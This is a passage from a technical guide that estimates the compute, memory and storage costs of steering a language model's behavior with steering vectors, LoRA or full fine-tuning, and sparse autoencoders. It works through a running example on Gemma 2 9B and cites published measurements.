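Steering vectors can be optimized from a single example, as in work by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) that Bao and colleagues cite. In the running example, one step on one 200-token text takes 5.5 × 10¹² FLOPs, so about 95 steps need as much arithmetic as the full forward pass over all 144 texts (own estimates).

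The elapsed time will be longer than the arithmetic alone requires. One step's arithmetic takes 14 milliseconds at the assumed speed, but if overhead stretches each step to a tenth of a second, 95 steps take almost ten seconds (own estimates). The main saving is in data, since a developer can write the single example by hand. However, the vector may learn the example's wording along with the behavior, so testing it on other prompts may use up the compute saved on training.

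### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A developer who can score responses but has no examples of good ones can train the vector with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the program adjusts the vector to make high-scoring responses more probable. The responses should come from the current version of the steered model, so the program must keep generating new ones as the vector changes.

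Generating a token takes 2N FLOPs and training on it at layer 20 takes another 3.05N, for a total of 5.05N, compared with 8N when all weights are trained. Freezing the weights saves much less time than compute. If generation runs at a tenth as many FLOPs per second as training, it takes up 87 percent of the run, and freezing the weights shortens the run by only 11 percent (own estimates). If the reward function is a large model, its forward passes add more compute.

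If the running example's model went through 500 updates, each with 256 responses of 500 tokens, it would generate 64 million tokens. Generation and training together would take 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, almost 370 times as many as ten epochs on the 144 texts. If generation ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the run would take about nine GPU-hours (own estimates).

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) report measurements for image generation in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over many steps. The researchers froze one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and used reinforcement learning to train only 188 vectors, spread over the outputs of its blocks. The vectors contain 289,000 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA adapter of a comparable model.

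One set of vectors was trained to produce images that people prefer, and another to render requested text correctly. Both sets achieved slightly larger reward gains than published models whose adapters were trained by reinforcement learning.

| Goal of the vectors | Updates | Images generated (576 per update) | GPU-hours (NVIDIA B200) | Share of the adapter's reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 1,300 | 749,000 | 123 | 103.6% |
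| Text rendering | 1,500 | 864,000 | 183 | 104.6% |

These runs took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds of GPU time per image in total (own estimate). The small number of trained parameters did not keep the compute low. Because some of the vectors sit in early blocks, backpropagation also had to run through almost the whole network.

Meral and colleagues also trained vectors without using a reward. They took a model that someone else had already tuned by reinforcement learning and fitted vectors so that the frozen original reproduced the tuned model's predictions at each step. On the same image model, this took 8.9 H100 GPU-hours for human preference and 6.9 for text rendering, including the time to sample 10,000 images for each goal. The fitted vectors recovered 91 percent of the reward gain for preference and 94 percent for text rendering. Averaging the activation differences between the two models recovered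 61 and 22 percent, so gradient training added far more for text rendering.

The gap between 8.9 and 123 GPU-hours is consistent with sampling taking up much of the GPU time, since reinforcement learning generated about 75 times as many images for human preference. The gap in computation is probably wider than the gap in hours, because the B200 is a faster chip than the H100. The 8.9 hours also exclude the compute needed to produce the tuned model that fitting imitates.

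These GPU-hour figures do not apply directly to language models, where the total depends on the length of the responses and the compute needed to score them. The approach can still work there. Meral and colleagues cite experiments by Sinii and colleagues in which steering vectors trained on a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of a language model. A compute estimate for such a run should start with the number of updates, the responses per update and the tokens per response, before considering the size of the vector.

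## Fine-tuning with LoRA or with all weights

Full fine-tuning trains each weight matrix W, while LoRA freezes W and trains the thin matrices B and A. Their shared inner dimension is the rank r, and a low rank means few trainable numbers. LoRA often trains less than 1 percent as many numbers as full fine-tuning, but it reduces the arithmetic by only about a third. It reduces memory use by much more than that.

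### Why LoRA takes two thirds of the arithmetic

For a square matrix W with side n, full fine-tuning takes the 3n² multiply-add pairs per token counted earlier: n² each for the forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients. Thinking Machines derives the corresponding count for LoRA:

- The forward pass through W and the activation gradients still take n² pairs each.
- The program skips the gradient for W, because W is frozen.
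- A and B hold nr numbers each. Each needs a forward pass, activation gradients and weight gradients, at 3nr pairs per matrix, or 6nr for the two.

LoRA therefore takes 2n² + 6nr pairs. Dividing by 3n² gives its share of the cost of full fine-tuning:

2/3 + 2r/n

In the running example, with activation length n = 3,584 and a LoRA rank of 16, full fine-tuning takes 38.5 million pairs per token. LoRA takes 25.7 million for the frozen matrix and 0.34 million for the adapter, together 67.6 percent of the count for full fine-tuning (own estimate).

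The saving shrinks as the rank rises. At rank 256, LoRA takes 81 percent as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning on the same square matrix, and at a rank of about 600 (n/6) it saves nothing (own estimates). LoRA saves slightly more on real models because their feed-forward matrices are longer on one side. Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion adapter parameters for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256 on all layers, which means LoRA takes about 75 percent as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning (own estimate). Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used training software, quotes about 67 percent in its guide to the Thinking Machines results. The same guide recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning, so a budget that follows this advice should use a figure higher than 67 percent.

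The derivation also leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. These involve no trainable weights, so LoRA needs as much compute for them as full fine-tuning does. At 8,192 tokens of context, where attention adds about 15 percent to the running example's forward pass, LoRA's compute rises from 67 to about 71 percent of full fine-tuning's (own estimate).

Adapters on every layer require activation gradients through the whole network. If a developer places them only on layers 21 to 42, the backward pass can stop at layer 21, and the compute per token falls from about 4N to about 3N, as it does for a steering vector at layer 20. Adapters on those layers may be enough for some behaviors but not others, so this needs testing.

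### The running example over ten epochs

| Ten passes over 28,800 tokens | FLOPs per token | Total FLOPs (own estimate) | Time on one GPU (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at layer 20 | 3.05N | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 20 seconds |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | slightly over 4N | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 26 seconds |
| Full fine-tuning | 6N | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 39 seconds |

These totals use all 144 texts, and training on only the 72 that show the behavior halves them.

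At this scale, LoRA saves 13 seconds of arithmetic compared with full fine-tuning, which is less time than many systems need to load the model. The FLOP count is therefore little reason to prefer either method for a single behavior and a small dataset.

### Where the memory goes

Most fine-tuning programs use Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each trainable weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. In a common mixed-precision setup, the model runs with two-byte weights, but the program also keeps a four-byte copy of each weight because many updates are too small to register in a two-byte number. Full fine-tuning with this setup needs 16 bytes per parameter.

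A rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Gemma 2 9B has about 54 million parameters, or 0.6 percent of the model's size. LoRA needs the 16 bytes per parameter only for the adapter's parameters.

| What the program stores | Bytes per trainable parameter | Full fine-tuning, GB (own estimate) | LoRA at rank 16, GB (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the passes | 2 | 18 | 18.1, nearly all frozen |
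| Gradients | 2 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Four-byte copy of the weights | 4 | 36 | 0.2 |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 36 | 0.2 |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 36 | 0.2 |
| Total | 16 | 144 | 19 |

The earlier figure of 126 GB is based on four-byte gradients and no extra copy of the weights. Programs differ in both, so a planner should check the settings before choosing hardware. Either total exceeds the memory of one 80 GB GPU, while the LoRA run needs only slightly more than the 18 GB taken up by the weights alone.

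Quantized LoRA also shrinks the frozen weights by storing them at about four bits each, which cuts their memory from 18 GB to 4.5 GB and the total to between 5 and 6 GB (own estimate). The arithmetic stays the same because the program converts the weights back to a higher precision before multiplying. The conversion adds some work, so quantized LoRA can run more slowly than ordinary LoRA on a GPU that has room for both.

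These totals exclude the activations needed for the backward pass. With adapters on all 42 layers, the activations for a batch of eight 200-token texts take up about 10 GB under the assumptions used earlier for steering vectors, twice as much as for a vector at layer 20 (own estimate). LoRA does not reduce this memory use, and on long texts the activations can take up more memory than the weights.

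Developers can also save memory by changing the optimizer. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, calculated the memory needed to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Full fine-tuning with Adam needs 1,873 MB for weights, gradients and optimizer averages. GaLoRE, which also trains all the weights but compresses Adam's averages, needs 939 MB, and rank-2 LoRA needs 476 MB. But GaLoRE took 38 minutes to train in their timing test, compared with 21 minutes for plain Adam.

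Storage follows the same pattern. A rank-16 adapter for the running example takes about 0.1 GB on disk, while full fine-tuning produces a new 18 GB model for every behavior. For 500 behaviors, the adapters would take 54 GB and the full models 9,000 GB (own estimates).

### Fewer trainable parameters, similar training times

In a timing test by Mrabah and colleagues, training time depended only weakly on the number of trainable parameters. They adapted CLIP to recognize scenes, using 16 example images per class. Full fine-tuning with Adam trained about 123 million parameters in 21 minutes, while LoRA trained about half a million in 19 minutes. Training only the scale and shift parameters in the model's normalization layers took 17 minutes. All three methods run the whole network forward and send gradients back through it.

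LoRA saved about 10 percent here, less than the one-third that the FLOP rule predicts. Part of each run was probably work that both methods share, such as loading and cropping images.

The outliers in the test have other explanations. CoOp, which trains a few artificial words in the text prompt, took 78 minutes, but it ran for 200 epochs, compared with 30 for the methods above. Per epoch, it was faster than full fine-tuning (own estimate). The fastest method, at 4 minutes, trained a small classifier on top of frozen image features. It did not need to send gradients through CLIP, and its time excludes computing those features.

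Training fewer parameters can even take longer. *GIVA* (Gangwar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with methods that freeze B and A too and train only lists of scaling factors. These methods train very few parameters but often need a high rank to perform well. The times below are for Qwen 2 0.5B, a small language model, on 15,000 commonsense questions.

| Method | Rank | Trainable parameters, as a share of the model | Training time |
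|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 16 | 1.180% | 11 minutes |
| VeRA | 1,024 | 0.058% | 27 minutes |
| OSoRA | 1,024 | 0.048% | 23 minutes |
| GiVA | 64 | 0.035% | 12 minutes |

VeRA trained a twentieth as many parameters as LoRA but took about two and a half times as long. Although VeRA freezes B and A, the program must still multiply by them in both the forward and backward passes. For an n × n weight matrix W and rank r, this adds 4nr multiply-add pairs to the 2n² for W. At rank 1,024, the extra work exceeds the work for W whenever n is below 2,048, and the activations of Qwen 2 0.5B have only 896 numbers (own estimate).

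The choice of adapter affects training time less in larger models. On OLMo 2 7B, trained on math problems, LoRA took 2 hours 54 minutes, GiVA 2 hours 57 minutes and VeRA 3 hours 26 minutes. GiVA can use a lower rank because it computes A from the gradient of the first step of full fine-tuning. This requires full weight gradients for one batch, followed by a matrix decomposition. This setup needs more memory than the training that follows if the program holds all the gradients at once.

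None of these timings show LoRA saving more than the FLOP rule allows, but Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, report a saving of over 80 percent. They trained TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on 1,000 examples to explain why a program was or wasn't classified as malware. The LoRA run that produced this saving had a rank of 256 and trained 15.5 percent of the parameters.

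The difference in FLOPs cannot explain a saving that large. The full fine-tuning run used gradient checkpointing, which repeats the forward pass and raises compute from 6N to 8N FLOPs per token. Even if the LoRA run didn't use checkpointing, the difference in FLOPs would account for a saving of only a little over a third (own estimate).

Memory is the more likely cause, since full fine-tuning was limited to the 8 GB of a consumer graphics card. Weights, gradients and Adam's two averages for 1.1 billion parameters take up 8.8 GB even at two bytes per number, while the LoRA run needs roughly 4 to 5 GB (own estimates). A program that runs out of GPU memory has to keep moving data to and from slower ordinary memory. Gravereaux and Islam did not isolate this effect, so the 80 percent saving describes only one model on one small card. On hardware with enough memory for both methods, the saving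 should be a third or less.

### When LoRA needs no extra steps

LoRA uses less compute per token than full fine-tuning, but it may need more tokens to learn as much. At rank 16 in the running example, the compute saving disappears if LoRA needs about 48 percent more training steps (own estimate).

*LoRA Without Regret*, the Thinking Machines article that derives the two-thirds rule, tests this directly. John Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They compared the methods by loss at each training step and tried a range of learning rates for every setup.

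The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both puts at least one method at a disadvantage. The effect on scores can be large. When Limozin and colleagues switched from their usual full fine-tuning setup to another team's, which had a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size, the average benchmark score fell from 53.8 to 48.3.

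With well-chosen learning rates, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. LoRA used less compute per token and needed no extra steps, so the whole run took less compute. Thinking Machines gives two conditions for this result.

The adapters must cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. Many earlier projects put adapters only on the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Raising the rank does not make up for leaving out the feed-forward blocks.

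The adapter must also have enough capacity for the data. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning after that, but more slowly per step.

Thinking Machines suggests a rough way to check whether an adapter has enough capacity for its training data. A neural network can store about two bits per parameter, and memorizing a typical dataset takes at most about one bit per token. In the running example, a rank-1 adapter has about 3.4 million parameters and could store about 6.8 million bits, more than 200 times the most that the 28,800 tokens should require. A rank-16 adapter would reach its limit at around 108 million tokens (own estimates). The two-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, so it only indicates the order of magnitude. Still, capacity is very unlikely to be a problem when controlling one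 behavior with a few hundred short texts.

On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA was only slightly worse than full fine-tuning at 32 examples per batch, but it fell further behind as batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods reached their best loss with small batches, so the problem mainly affects teams that use large batches to keep many GPUs busy.

These experiments measured loss on datasets far larger than 144 texts. They support the claim that LoRA needs no more steps than full fine-tuning, but they didn't test whether the two methods produce equally reliable behavior controls.

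There is also evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when they reach a similar loss. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compared the main directions of the weight matrices that the two methods produce. LoRA had added strong new directions, called "intruder dimensions", that were nearly unrelated to those of the original matrix. Full fine-tuning had added few. Models with intruder dimensions performed as well on the new task but had forgotten more of what they had learned before.

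The two results are compatible, since one concerns how fast a model learns its new task and the other what happens to its other abilities. A compute estimate can still include LoRA's FLOP saving, but a team that picks LoRA because its loss matches full fine-tuning should also budget for tests on unrelated tasks.

### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on all weights takes 8N FLOPs per sampled token (2N to generate it and 6N to train on it). LoRA lowers the training part to slightly over 4N and the total to about 6N, which saves about a quarter of the total compute, compared with about a third for training alone.

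The saving in time is smaller still. The earlier example of 500 updates, each with 256 responses of 500 tokens, produces 64 million tokens. If generation runs at a tenth of the assumed speed, the 9-billion-parameter model needs the following (own estimates):

| | FLOPs | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 8.0 GPU-hours | 2.4 GPU-hours | 10.4 GPU-hours |
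| LoRA, low rank | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.0 GPU-hours | 1.6 GPU-hours | 9.6 GPU-hours |

LoRA shortens this run by about 8 percent. Generating shorter responses, or fewer of them, would save more than switching methods.

The 8N rule leaves out the forward pass over the prompts, which is minor when responses are long. It also leaves out the 2N per token that some training methods add by comparing the model with its original version to keep it from drifting too far. With LoRA, this comparison doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because the program can switch off the adapter to recover the original.

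Limozin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. Each update used 128 math problems, with eight responses per problem and about 4,200 tokens per response. Fifty updates took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about half as many as the supervised stage. Their standard run had 500 updates, which would take roughly ten times as many FLOPs as the short run (own estimate). The standard run averaged 57.0 on math benchmarks, and the short run, with a learning rate five times as high, averaged 55.6.

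Very small adapters are enough for this kind of training. In Thinking Machines' experiments on math problems, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to the reward, which carries about one bit of information per response, however long the response is. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits.

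Hugging Face's engineers repeated the comparison on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, over 500 training steps. Rank-1 LoRA matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning and used much less memory. The result supports choosing a low rank for reinforcement learning, but the run still takes a lot of compute because the model must generate every response.

A project can also cost much more than a single run. Tina, a 2025 project that trained small reasoning models with LoRA and reinforcement learning, reported a cost of $9 to reproduce its best model and $526 to reproduce all its experiments. A team might pay close to $9 if it can reuse Tina's settings, but should plan for many runs if it has to find its own.

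## Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from billions of tokens of ordinary text, and nearly all of its computation happens before anyone picks a behavior. Steering vectors and fine-tuning both start from example texts for one behavior.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. For an activation x of length d, the SAE computes

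f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc turns x into M numbers, one for each latent, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. The sum x̂ approximates x.

Training minimizes

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of nonzero latents multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one. Raising λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Developers usually train several SAEs with different values of λ because they don't know in advance which balance will be most useful.

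*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to choose λ. Its TopK version keeps the k largest latents for each token, sets the others to zero and drops the second term from the loss.

### Two costs with different rules

The two matrices hold 2dM weights. At six FLOPs per weight and token, SAE training takes

6 × 2dM × T = 12dMT

This slightly overstates the minimum. Training needs no gradient for x, because nothing below the encoder is being trained, so an efficient program could use about 10dMT.

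The SAE is trained on activations collected by running the language model over the training text. Collecting them takes 2NT FLOPs, or fewer if the pass stops at the SAE's layer.

In the running example, a full forward pass takes 18 billion FLOPs per token. Training an SAE adds 0.7 billion with 16,384 latents, 5.6 billion with 131,072, and 45 billion with a million. For SAEs with up to about 420,000 latents, collecting activations with full passes takes more compute than training (own estimates).

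The language model stays frozen, so its activations do not depend on the SAE. One collection run can therefore supply training data for SAEs of many widths and sparsity levels, and a full pass produces activations for every layer. Training each additional SAE adds another 12dMT.

### Why training takes billions of tokens

An SAE can only learn a latent from tokens on which it is active, and most latents are rarely active. If 100 of 131,072 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on one token in 1,300. It would be active about 22 times in the 28,800 tokens of the running example and about 6 million times in 8 billion tokens. Something that occurs once in 10 million tokens would almost certainly be missing from the 28,800 tokens, but would appear about 800 times in the 8 billion (own estimates).

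Wider SAEs, which have more latents, need more training tokens. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until their loss stopped improving and found that the number of tokens required grew roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4, where M is the number of latents. Doubling M therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tokens and three times as much SAE training compute (own estimate). Larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. The largest SAE in the study had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

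Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind increased the token count more slowly. They used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 latents, 8 billion for intermediate widths, and 16 billion for SAEs with a million latents. They therefore used 4 times as many tokens for 64 times as many latents, while an exponent of 0.6 would give 12 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues recommend stopping somewhat before convergence in practice.

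Training can use compute on latents that never become useful. A latent is dead if it has stopped activating, but a standard program still multiplies by its weights at every step. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7 percent in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gives dead latents something to reconstruct. They also cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. A budget should therefore measure compute per live latent.

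### One Gemma Scope SAE

For layer 20, which the running example uses, Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with M = 131,072 on 8 billion tokens. With d = 3,584, the SAE has 0.94 billion weights.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOPs (own estimate) | Time on one GPU (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection with full passes | 2 × 9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 100 hours |
| Collection stopping after layer 20 | 7.9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 44 hours |
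| SAE training | 12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 8 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 31 hours |

One SAE therefore takes 75 to 131 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Training it at five sparsity levels adds another 125 GPU-hours but requires no further collection of activations.

The training figure can be checked against a timing from Lieberum and colleagues, who report that one batch for an SAE of this width takes 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google AI processor. At 4,096 activations per batch, 8 billion tokens make 1.95 million batches, which take 24.4 hours, or 195 chip-hours (own estimate).

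The 12dM rule is also consistent with the chip's listed speed. By that rule, one batch takes 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, so each chip performs 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs per second. Lieberum and colleagues put utilization at 50.8 percent, which implies a peak of 1.26 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, close to the 1.23 × 10¹⁴ that Google lists for this chip. The running example assumes a GPU about six times as fast, so 195 chip-hours become 31 GPU-hours.

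Training an SAE of this width takes a manageable 15 GB of memory, with four bytes each for every weight, its gradient and Adam's two averages. An SAE with a million latents needs 120 GB, which requires splitting it across several accelerators (own estimates).

### Storing activations or computing them again

A team can save activations to disk and train several SAEs on them. Lieberum and colleagues store each of an activation's 3,584 numbers in four bytes. At that size, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up 115 terabytes, which matches their figure of about 100 TiB for one site. They trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, which carries the layer's final result. Storing each number in two bytes would halve the disk space needed.

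The disks must also be fast enough to read 1.3 GB per second if the example SAE is to be trained in 24 hours (own estimate), in line with the paper's requirement of more than 1 GiB per second. Lieberum and colleagues use shared servers that read each batch from disk once and pass it to several training jobs.

They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once, and they expected this to hold in general. But the comparison depends on what a team pays for disks and processors. Renting space for 115 terabytes at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month costs $2,300 a month. Regenerating the activations takes up to 100 GPU-hours, or $200 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier (own estimates). At these rental prices, regenerating the activations once is cheaper than storing them for a month.

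Storing activations on disk best suits a team that owns its disks and expects to retrain repeatedly. Google DeepMind, for example, wanted to vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain SAEs at will. A team that already knows which SAEs it wants can train them all at once while the language model runs, and discard each activation after use. Lieberum and colleagues also favor this approach when disk space is limited or disks are slow.

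Even then, the program needs a temporary buffer to hold activations while it shuffles them. Training programs usually shuffle because neighboring tokens in a text have similar activations. The Gemma Scope pipeline shuffled activations in groups of about a million, and each group would occupy 14 GB for one site (own estimate).

### From one SAE to a suite

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. It contains over 400 sparse autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. The project saved about 20 PiB of activations and, according to Lieberum and colleagues, used over 20 percent as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), instead puts the compute at about 15 percent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used by the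 larger teacher model.

The two figures agree. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens.

| Basis | Calculation | FLOPs (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of GPT-3 | 0.20 × 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10²² |
| 15% of Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 × 6 × 9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² | 6.5 × 10²² |
| 12dMT for every SAE in the suite | 5 sparsity levels × 1.2 × 10²² | 6.0 × 10²² |

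The last row applies the training formula to every width, site and layer in the paper's overview and assumes five sparsity levels for each. It leaves out failed runs and runs used to test settings, so the close match is partly luck, but the match still supports using the formula for planning. At the assumed speed, 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs take about 44,000 GPU-hours.

Collecting activations accounts for less than 2 percent of this total if one pass through each model supplies all its sites (own estimate). For a single SAE, collection with full passes took three quarters of the compute. A team training one SAE can therefore save the most compute in collection, but a team training hundreds would save more by reducing the number of SAEs, their width or their token count.

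### Gemma Scope 2 and dictionaries that span layers

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) announced a successor to Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

Part of the growth comes from covering five model sizes in both base and chat versions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes dictionaries that span several layers. In one kind, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers use these dictionaries to trace computations across many layers.

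Such a latent needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it contributes to. Across L layers, there are L(L + 1)/2 pairs of a reading layer and a writing layer, and each pair needs its own decoder matrix. Four layers need 10 decoder matrices instead of 4, and 42 layers need 903 instead of 42 (own estimates, assuming equal numbers of latents per layer). Parameters and simple FLOP counts therefore grow with the square of the number of layers.

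McDougall and colleagues used special GPU and TPU routines that skip inactive latents, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers, so the team split the decoders across many devices. They also initialized the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer SAEs, trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, and limited crosscoders, another type of multi-layer dictionary, to four layers per model.

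Steering at one layer, as in the running example, doesn't require a multi-layer dictionary.

### Using a released SAE

Downloading an SAE avoids the whole 75 to 131 GPU-hours. The example SAE's weights take up 3.8 GB at four bytes each (own estimate). Many open models now have at least one release:

- *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.
- Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* adds a much larger Llama model. Goodfire is an interpretability company.
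- *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per SAE, for a total of 544 SAEs (own count).
- *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B.
- Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

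Released SAEs must match the model's version, such as base or instruction-tuned, as well as its name. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, and only Qwen3.5-27B has SAEs for the instruction-tuned version. The release must also include the layer the team wants to use. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31, so a team could use one for the running example, but there is none for layer 25.

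### Adapting a base-model SAE to the chat model

An SAE trained on the base model often works on the chat version, but it may lack the latent a developer needs. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites two relevant studies. One found a latent for refusing requests in an SAE trained on chat data but not in one trained on a general text collection. The other found that base-model SAEs worked on the chat versions of some language models but not others.

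McDougall and colleagues initialized their chat SAEs from the finished base-model SAEs instead of random weights, then continued training on conversations. The user prompts came from public datasets and the responses from the Gemma 3 chat models. This initialization sped up convergence, and earlier work at DeepMind had found that most latents carry over.

Suppose this stage uses 100 million tokens. For the running example, training the SAE would take 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and collecting activations up to layer 20 would take another 7.9 × 10¹⁷, which together come to about one GPU-hour. If the chat model must write all 100 million tokens, generation adds 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and about 12.5 GPU-hours, at a tenth of the speed assumed for training and collection (own estimates). Reusing existing conversations from the same model would therefore save more compute than shortening the training run.

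### Training one layer on fewer tokens

To steer at one layer, a developer can also train a single SAE on much less text. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used 500 million tokens to train SAEs with 131,072 latents on two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each on a single GPU. About 35 percent of the tokens came from chats and 64 percent from general text. Training on that many tokens would take 5 to 8 GPU-hours in the running example, depending on where collection stops (own estimate).

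*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports training and evaluation times measured on one H100 GPU. Training an SAE took about 12 hours on 1.5 billion tokens and about 3 hours on 300 million. Training 16 such SAEs took about 84 hours, but evaluating them at intermediate stages took 500 to 650 hours. That is two to three hours for each saved version (own estimate), so running the six evaluations once on an SAE trained on 300 million tokens takes nearly as long as training it.

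At the low end of compute, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a developer's upload to a model-sharing site, contains SAEs for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each was trained on only 110 million tokens of code. By the FLOP rules, training the whole set takes about 16 GPU-hours (own estimate). The suite doesn't show that SAEs trained this way work well outside code.

Training an SAE on fewer tokens lowers its quality, most of all for wide dictionaries. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured this on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. Explained variance is the share of the variation in held-out activations that the SAE reproduces.

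| Latents | Explained variance after 128 million tokens | After 640 million | After 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

Training on a tenth of the tokens lowered reconstruction quality by 1.4 percentage points for the narrowest SAE and 4.7 for the widest. The widest SAE still reconstructed activations better after 128 million tokens than the narrowest did after 1.28 billion, with about a seventh of the compute if activations are collected using full passes (own estimate). But Gao and colleagues caution against comparing SAEs of different widths by reconstruction alone, because a wider dictionary can reach low error more easily but doesn't necessarily contain more useful latents.

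Measured GPU-hours can also be misleading when setups differ. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained an SAE at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B in 116 A100 GPU-hours. An SAE for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352 GPU-hours on the same 80 GB of text and with the same ratio of latents to d. The second run should need less computation under the FLOP rules, so the threefold increase probably reflects lower utilization on its eight GPUs than on the first run's four.

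### Replaying a small set of activations

Koriagin and colleagues also collect a small buffer of activations and train on it repeatedly, so the number of training steps doesn't depend on the number of different activations. This reduces collection and storage, but SAE training still takes 12dMT.

They compared buffers with between 1/128 and all of the total token count. Very small buffers gave poor reconstructions however often the program replayed them, because repetition cannot supply a feature that the buffer lacks. Beyond a certain size, new activations added almost nothing. At 1.28 billion training tokens, these were the smallest buffers within half a percentage point of the best explained variance:

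| Latents | Different activations needed | Passes over the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 |

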